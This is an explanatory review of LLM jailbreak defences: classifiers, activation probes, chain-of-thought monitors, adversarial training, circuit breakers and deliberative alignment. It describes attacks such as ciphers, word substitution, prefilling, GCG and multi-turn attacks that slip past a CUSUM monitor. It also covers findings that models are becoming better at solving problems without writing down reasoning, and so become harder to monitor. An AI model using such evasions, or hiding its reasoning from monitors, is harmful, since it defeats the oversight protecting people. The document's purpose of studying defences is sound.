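Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, apply the same principle to agents in general. They would treat the model as an "untrusted component" and have the surrounding system enforce the security requirements. They consider efforts to make the model itself more robust worth continuing but "insufficient on their own". *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) says the danger is greatest when an agent reads untrusted material, has access to private data and can act on the outside world. Under those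 conditions, "deterministic guarantees are unavailable without architectural mediation", meaning something outside the model has to control what it may do. O'Reilly's *beyond prompt injection* recommends checking each proposed action against an "external, deterministic policy", whatever the agent's reason for proposing it.

These writers are mainly concerned with actions. The other half of the reply is that learned judges suit harmful content, because nobody knows how to write a rule for it. Timm and colleagues designed half of their 360 test requests so that the harm lay in the technical content, with no stated bad intent and no easy way to make the request innocent by rewording. Even specialists partly disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were. When experts disagree about where the boundary lies, a programmer can't write it as code, but a model can learn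 an approximate one from examples.

The two problems also differ in how useful an imperfect defence is. One successful injection can empty a mailbox, and an exact rule can sometimes prevent that. Most harmful content can't be caught by an exact rule, so the realistic alternative to a good learned filter is a worse one. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the best models to zero-days, software flaws still unknown to the defender. They are hard to find, and heavy use gives the defender a chance to notice them and retrain the monitors. This may deter a criminal who needs steady help with many tasks. It helps less in biology, where, as Goertzel points out, a single success could be enough.

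This division is not exact, however. A user who persuades an agent to break into a company's network has jailbroken it, although the harm is an action. Whether that action is a crime or an authorised security test may depend on a contract that the program could check. Conversely, a rule against disclosing confidential information works only if a person or program can recognise such information. Rules can also allow too much. Willison describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot accepted any address belonging to Microsoft Teams, until a researcher found one that would forward data elsewhere. It is therefore safer to choose remedies by the judgement each case requires than by the name of the attack.

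### Where the three positions part

The skeptics and those who reply to them disagree about which components caused the gains, whether the gains will last, how symbolic defences perform when tried, and what counts as neural.

FAR.AI's evidence on causes is suggestive. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 resisted jailbreaks much better in biology than in chemistry, and since the same network handled both subjects, its size cannot explain the difference. Gleave thinks developers worked on biology first, though he adds that biology's boundaries are clearer. He also reports that the best models have become harder to jailbreak even without their external safeguards. But some of the improvement comes from refusing more. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. A skeptic could fairly say that such a broad restriction does not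 show much understanding of harm. To separate these causes, researchers would have to switch off one layer of defence at a time and repeat the same attacks, keeping the false refusal rate constant.

Whether the gains last depends on how attackers respond. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers usually test defences with static attacks or weak automated searches, when they should use adaptive attacks. FAR.AI's comparison left those out. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested six published defences on six locally run models with attacks that work through meaning, and the assumptions behind the defences largely failed. One defence, SmoothLLM, increased the attack success rate on the model Phi-4 by 14%. Another used a CUSUM monitor, which adds up small signs of trouble during a conversation. In its usual form,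 it keeps a total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is the suspicion score of turn t and k an allowance for normal variation, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If every turn scores below k, the total stays at zero however long the conversation lasts. In the tests, 87.9% of multi-turn jailbreaks never set off the alarm. These were not the layered systems of the leading companies, so the result does not refute Gleave, but it does show how a defence can be sound against one kind of attack and nearly blind to another.

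The leading companies may also lose advantages they have now. Gleave worries that developers will build models that reason in internal states instead of text, which would leave no written reasoning for his preferred monitor to check. He expects attackers to put in more effort as more capable models become more valuable to them. At the end of November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the pause will last until the company has better systems for flagging harmful activity. A skeptic can cite this as evidence that today's safeguards are not good enough for the next models, although Anthropic expects to improve them.

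The absence of symbolic defences from the best-defended models does not show how well they work, since it could mean that they failed or that hardly anyone tried them. Goertzel published no test results, and FAR.AI compared commercial models without testing alternative designs. A fair comparison would test symbolic or hybrid defences against learned ones on the same attacks and harmless requests, with similar budgets.

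The last disagreement is partly about words. OpenAI trains models to reason explicitly about its safety policies, and Anthropic has a model score answers against written principles. A skeptic might say these methods partly adopt the remedy, since they involve explicit rules and step-by-step reasoning. But they are neural by the definition in the fourth premise, because learned parameters determine what the rules mean and whether a request breaks them. Account bans and deposits are ordinary rules, but a ban can still depend on a learned judgement, since it often begins with an alarm from a trained monitor.

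## Trained classifiers that screen inputs, outputs and internal activity

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most thoroughly documented learned defences. Two papers explain how the company built them, how much computing power they need and how long people spent trying to break them. The first version dates from January 2025, and a successor that needs much less computing power followed a year later. Both versions use trained filters to monitor conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and block those that would help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

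### From written rules to a trained filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tried to remove jailbreaks by fine-tuning the model on attacks that had worked. What it learned from attacks in ordinary text did not reliably carry over to attacks written as code, which is the kind of failure Marcus would expect. They therefore built separate classifiers, in five steps:

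1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include buying or purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include school chemistry and common medicines. The permitted list is essential for keeping false refusals down.
2. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
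3. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often several at once. A language model also invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. They added harmless material collected from contractors.
5. They fine-tuned two language models on the result. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the reply.

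The developers use the rules to generate training data, but no program applies the rules when a request arrives. If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

The output classifier has a difficult job because users see a reply as the model writes it. It can't wait for the end, so after every token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. For a reply of T tokens with the label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

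λ × N + L(y, p₁) + L(y, p₂) + … + L(y, p_T)

where pₜ is the estimate after t tokens and L is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. N is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which stops the classifier from straying too far from the language model it started as, and λ sets how much N counts. If an estimate crosses the threshold, the system stops the reply. Some harmful text could still appear before that happens, so Sharma and colleagues examined what users would have seen by the time the classifier intervened. The visible part was already harmful in about 1.2% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

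### What attackers achieved against the first version

Anthropic tested a prototype and an improved version. Over two months, 183 active outside participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Each had to find one method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. A language model graded the answers using a marking scheme for each question, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the marks of an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports contained a method that worked on all ten. One appeared to, but the researchers traced its success to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical.

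This test also produced unusually direct evidence about which component did the work. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against systems with different layers switched on:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

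On these prompts, the classifiers contributed far more than the model's own training. The comparison has two weaknesses. Many attackers had reworded the questions so heavily that even a model without safeguards seldom gave a useful answer, which is why the first rate is only 16%. The false refusal rate also changed, because the classifiers that cut the rate to 0.5% refused 44% of traffic. Improved classifiers for the same subjects refused only about 1.74% of traffic and let even fewer of these attacks through, but nobody had designed the attacks to beat them.

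The best-known figures come from another set of improved classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. They then ran about 10,000 synthetic attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, the attack success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. This increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant, but it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

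Sharma and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a conversation was harmful, with and without examples. This approach stopped fewer attacks than the trained classifiers, refused more harmless requests and cost more. Robustness generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of varying it. Size and data, which the skeptics had said would not make neural networks reliable, both helped a good deal but did not make the classifiers fully reliable.

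The attacks in that test were static, so Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with a harmless word such as "water".

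The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. Even so, the result shows that the first version made universal jailbreaks difficult but did not rule them out.

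Partial protection can still matter a great deal if a project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step must succeed. With full help from a model, each step works 95% of the time, and with half the detail, 50% of the time. Their best attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of full help and a 40% chance of partial help. The average chance of success per step is then

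0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with full help and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with the protected model. This calculation exaggerates the effect because it treats the steps as independent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could often recover from a mistake by asking again.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

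The 2026 version was developed in response to attacks on the first one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds that worked. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through something harmless, such as the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to put them together and answer. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The prompt explains these substitutions, but the output classifier processes only the reply, which looks like a text about food.

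These tricks can make the model's help worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. But defenders should not rely on this loss of accuracy. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave mentioned later Anthropic research in which it had almost disappeared in newer models.

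The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then keeps judging the reply in the context of that prompt. To compare designs, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew answers to at least six of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against a rebuilt version of the 2025 system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate per attempt. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because it used a larger model to read the replies.

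### Cascades and probes

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of them. In a cascade, a cheap first stage screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better second stage. The average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + r × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and r is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Since a first-stage alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal, the developers can set it to go off often, and a weaker classifier will do.

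Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade screened all traffic with a small classifier and escalated roughly 10% of it to a second classifier about three times as large. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so the way to reduce compute further was to make the first stage use less.

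They did this with an activation probe. When Claude processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to choose the next token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

z = w · h + b

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

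The researchers made two adjustments when training the probe. First, they averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens, because a single word can produce a freak high score. Second, they adjusted for the fact that each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. The shared paragraph is labelled "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout it. To prevent this, the researchers weighted the penalty at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged total. When the probe scores text as harmless, z is negative and the penalty is small, so it can correctly score the opening as harmless. A confident false alarm is penalized heavily. Leaving out either adjustment made the probe worse.

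On about 7,000 past exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as good a result as that of a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Combining the two worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to the Haiku classifier. The verdict on those depends on

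0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives a total of 2 and the classifier −1, the result is 0.65, which corresponds to a 66% probability of harm.

With a probe that uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1, or 0.055 units. That is about an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Their headline figure is a 40-fold reduction relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the study. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 system, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

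Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This does not settle Gleave's worry that one attack could fool both the probe and the main model, because the comparison left out the main model. The comparison also used a fixed collection of past attacks, so nobody was adapting attacks to the probe.

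OpenAI also uses cascades. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 begin with a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation concerns biology, and only then run a check that needs more compute. That first stage sorts by topic, whereas Anthropic's screens for signs of harm or a jailbreak. Gleave said that every developer whose models FAR.AI has examined, including Google, has some form of layered defence, but that its depth varies widely.

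### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The results for all four designs were as follows, with the cost of the rebuilt 2025 system set to 100:

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
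| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system, meaning a single attack that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, must have got answers to six or seven. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the questions in a domain, or six out of eight. The same attack might therefore have counted as universal in FAR.AI's comparison, although the questions and the marking were different.

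Whether a bounty programme finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who takes part. When the two-stage cascade was tested without the probe, no bounty hunter found an attack that got all eight questions answered. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic presents the final system as the most robust of the four, and it does have the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt. But the numbers are small. If m is the expected number of discoveries and they occur independently, the chance of one or none is

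e^(−m) × (1 + m)

If the final system were no better than the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and there would be a 48% chance of seeing one or none. If it were only as good as the rebuilt 2025 system, the same chance would be about 12%. The reduction in compute is therefore much better established than any gain in robustness since the first version.

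The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the original paper. But the rebuilt 2025 system refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs just before it. All these rates are averages across all users. People who work in chemistry or biology would probably see more refusals, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

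### The safety margin

Every classifier needs a threshold, and the developer has to choose which mistakes to accept. Suppose users send 100,000 questions about biology, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier gives each a score. Harmless questions score 0 on average and harmful ones 3. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The system blocks everything above the threshold:

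| Classifier | Threshold | Harmless questions blocked | Harmful questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | about 2,270 | about 16 |
| Original, with a safety margin | 1 | about 15,850 | about 2 |
| Better trained (harmful questions score 4) | 2 | about 2,270 | about 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 creates a safety margin, a band of probably harmless questions that the system blocks anyway. The lower threshold stops about 14 more harmful questions, but blocks roughly a thousand more harmless ones for each. The margin also catches some weak jailbreaks. If an attacker's disguise lowers the score of every harmful question by one point, 50 of the 100 get past the original classifier at a threshold of 2, but only about 16 do at a threshold of 1.

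For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Blocked requests went to a weaker Claude model, so false alarms disrupted users less than outright refusals would have, but there were many false alarms. A journalist who tried the model for Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* asked "What is protein?" the day after the release, and the system switched to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use it for other things while work on the classifier continued.

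By August, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution with advice from outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Switches to the weaker model over biology questions fell by about 85%. Most everyday questions about health or school biology now get through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the company gave no attack success rates from before and after the change. If Anthropic is right, the change resembles the step from the second row of the table to the third, and much of the original margin had made up for imprecise training, which better examples could fix.

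Gleave expects wide margins to remain common where they cost a developer little business. They suit biology better than computer security. Writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is similar to writing an ordinary operating system driver, and coding assistants bring in much of the developers' revenue. A margin wide enough to cover all suspicious code would drive away paying customers, so security classifiers have to be more precise.

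### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can read this text and stop the answer if the reasoning shows that the first model is about to give harmful help. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, called this "a unique opportunity for AI safety".

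Gleave ranked this layer first because the model's reasoning is in plain text. That is especially useful against ciphers, since a small filter may not understand a cipher that the large model reads easily. The monitor can also evaluate the model's argument for helping. In Gleave's example, a model repeatedly reasons that it may assist with anthrax because the user claims to work for the US government. A monitor trained to reject any help with anthrax can stop the answer regardless of that justification.

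Gleave estimated that almost any well-made layer of defence might catch at least 80% of attacks, but said that each new one adds less. He would therefore choose a few strong defences over many weak ones. These are an experienced tester's impressions, not results from a controlled comparison, and he said the value of each layer was hard to determine.

This kind of monitoring works only while models need to write down their reasoning and don't hide the revealing parts. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported encouraging evidence on the second condition, finding that leading models could do little to control what appeared in their reasoning, even when researchers asked them to.

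In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported less reassuring findings about how training affects both conditions. Models that had become better at predicting text in pretraining could solve more problems without written reasoning, and some changes to their architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make models better at controlling what they wrote. The researchers called both measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

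The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in December from its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes.

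These results do not show how often a jailbroken model could help with a weapon while writing nothing suspicious. The problems were mathematical, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the institute is mainly concerned with agents that misbehave on their own initiative. A model that only recalls dangerous facts may never have needed much written reasoning, in which case the monitor would have had to catch the answer itself. The loss of plain-text reasoning is most serious when an attacker has also disguised the answer, because the reasoning was then the easiest place to detect the harm.

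Activation probes do not have this weakness, since a model has internal states whether or not it writes anything down. If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will probably have to rely more on probes, and Gleave's warning about them would matter more.

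## Training the model itself: adversarial training, circuit breakers and reasoning about refusal

Classifiers and monitors leave the model itself unchanged. Developers can also retrain the model so that it helps less with harmful requests even when every filter misses them. The oldest way to do this is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to resist those attacks. Early versions worked well against attacks like those used in training but much less well against others, as Marcus's idea of training spaces would predict. Developers later tried to get around this limit by changing the model's internal states or by teaching it to reason about what it should refuse.

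### Adversarial training on images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training as a min-max problem. For images x with correct labels y, training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the penalty for a wrong answer, δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. The attacker solves the inner part of the formula by finding the change in S that raises L the most, and the developer solves the outer part by finding parameters that keep L small even then. If L stays small for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed.

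Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for a large network, so the researchers approximated it:

1. Start from a random allowed change to the image.
2. Calculate for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the penalty.
3. Move every pixel a small step in that direction, and trim any change that exceeds the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the network's parameters towards giving the altered image its original label.

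They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, letting the attack change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. An ordinary network labelled 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, more than doubling the errors, and the strongest attack reduced accuracy further to 45.8%. Results on handwritten digits were much better. A simple one-step attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, whereas the adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack. The tests were demanding because the attacking program used the defended network's own parameters to find its weak points.

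The gains depended heavily on the attacks used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on large one-step changes, the networks learned to handle those but gained no resistance to the multi-step attack. The digit network's resistance also fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger than those it had trained on. Larger networks coped better than small ones, which sometimes learned only to give every image the same label.

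In 2017, Mądry and colleagues suggested that "secure neural networks are within reach". For images, this forecast has held up worse than Marcus's remark in 2018 that nobody had found a robust solution. In 2024, Zou, Phan and colleagues still described the robustness of image recognition as "an open challenge" in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*.

### From pixels to prompts

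Adversarial training is harder to apply to language than to images because words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. An attack has to search through whole tokens instead. A widely used search called GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping them to make a compliant answer more probable. According to *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a standard test of attacks and defences, GCG needed about 20 minutes on a powerful chip to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. Generating new attacks from scratch at every training step would have been impractically slow.

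*HarmBench* also introduced a defence, R2D2, that avoids this by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them as training proceeds. In each of 500 rounds, the program takes eight attacks from the pool, runs five steps of GCG on each against the current model, and then trains the model on the results. Every 50 rounds it replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training minimises

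−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(refusal | x) + N

where x is the attack, t is the compliant text that the attack aims for, and N is the ordinary training penalty on harmless conversations. If the model gives t a probability of 0.9, the first term is about 2.3, and at a probability of 0.01 it is only 0.01. The second term rewards a refusal, and N helps the model to remain useful.

GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two versions of Llama 2. The test was adaptive in the sense that GCG searched for new attacks on each model. R2D2 also reduced the success of every other attack in the comparison, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG. In a later test by Zou and colleagues, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time, while PAIR, in which another language model writes and revises the prompts, succeeded 59.9% of the time. The training protected the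 model much better against strings of odd tokens than against persuasive prompts. It also slightly lowered the model's performance as an assistant, with a score of 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a comparable model.

*HarmBench* also found that larger models were no harder to jailbreak than smaller ones in the same family, across six families of models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed a great deal between families. Marcus was therefore right to predict that size alone would not help, but the differences between families suggest that developers could make a neural network more robust by training it differently.

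Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, removed the search through tokens altogether. Their method disturbs the model's activations, which a program can change by any small amount, just like pixels. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. Training alternates between two steps:

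- The attacker finds a disturbance δ, no larger than a set limit, that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer).
- The developer adjusts the model's parameters to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal).

The first step pushes the model towards giving harmful help, and the second teaches it to refuse anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers at once, but only at the prompt positions. They hoped this would generalise better than training on text because models represent ideas more abstractly in their layers, so one disturbance might represent many differently worded attacks.

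They applied the method to Llama-3-8B together with a related one that disturbs the numerical form of the input tokens:

| | Original model | More refusal training | Refusal and latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success of prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of many-shot attack with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
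| Score on MMLU, a knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Prefilling means that the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as a cheerful agreement to help. Extra refusal training alone made PAIR more successful, but the combined method made all four attacks less successful, even though the model had not trained on any of them. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. In tests on a Llama 2 model, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2.

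These results are encouraging evidence against the idea that a network can resist only the kinds of attack in its training data. But Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their model with prompts they found by hand. Neither their paper nor *HarmBench* documents any use of these defences in a commercial product, and the experiments used small open models.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues argued that training should target harmful outputs rather than the attacks that elicit them. Countless prompts could produce instructions for making a drug, but the instructions resemble one another, and so do the internal states that produce them. They therefore trained models to become incoherent when starting to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. They called this "circuit breaking", after the device that cuts off an electric current.

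The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to minimise

a × max(0, cos(h₀(harmful), h(harmful))) + b × ‖h₀(harmless) − h(harmless)‖

Here h₀ is the list of activations in the frozen copy and h is the list in the copy being trained, when both process the same text. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, and the maximum with 0 stops the push once they are at right angles to it. The second term is the distance between the two arrows for harmless text, so it keeps those activations where they were. During training, a falls from its full weight to half, while b rises from 0 to the same value.

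A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that developers want to change, so Zou and colleagues deleted the requests from the harmful examples and trained on the answers alone. The harmless examples included ordinary conversations, questions that only look dangerous and, for Llama-3, proper refusals to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

They tested the result with ordinary harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Some attacks used fixed text, while others searched for weaknesses in each model or altered its internal states directly:

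| | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Success of prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| False refusals in real conversations | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

The drop for prefilling is the clearest sign that the method worked as intended. Ordinary refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, so it offers little protection once an attacker has written the opening, but circuit breakers can still act later in the answer. Capability scores barely changed, but they do not measure the false refusal rate, which nearly tripled on Llama-3.

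Circuit breakers also depended on their training examples. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model resisted attacks best in its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Developers therefore have to cover the kinds of harmful answer they want to prevent, which is much less work than covering all possible prompts. They still need to know where harmful content begins, and even experts partly disagree about that.

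Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that the original tests of circuit breakers may have overestimated their resistance to attacks that manipulate the numerical form of the input. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) then found that experienced human testers, over several turns of conversation, got past circuit breakers and latent adversarial training far more often than automated attacks had.

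Gray Swan AI, where several of the inventors worked, offered Cygnet, a model with circuit breakers, through its API. Later work also used activation probes, which read a model's internal states instead of rerouting them. In Zou and colleagues' own comparison on Llama-3, at the same rate of false refusals, circuit breakers let through 3.1% of attacks and the best probe let through 6.8%, but Anthropic chose a probe for its 2026 system.

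### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI criticised ordinary safety training in terms that Marcus might have used. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), models had to work out the rules from large sets of labelled examples, which led to poorly drawn boundaries, and they had to answer immediately, without time to think about difficult cases. The company's solution was more training, this time on the text of the rules themselves:

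1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give the model a safety-related request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's written policy, and record its reasoning and its answer. The reasoning refers to the policy.
3. Use another model, which also has the policy, to discard poor examples.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts, and fine-tune the model on what remains. It now has to produce reasoning that refers to a policy it can't see, so it learns the policy's content.
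5. Apply reinforcement learning, with a grader that has access to the policy.

Anthropic's classifiers also start from written rules, but those rules are used only to generate training examples. Deliberative alignment trains the model to recall the rules and apply them in its reasoning, though the model still does both through learned parameters.

OpenAI illustrates the method with a request written in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places after it. The user asks how to take payments for a pornographic website without being traced by the police, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, the o1 model decodes the text, identifies the trick and refers to the rule against helping people evade the law. It then refuses. A model trained only to refuse suspicious wording might have missed this request, because the wording is unreadable until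 it is decoded.

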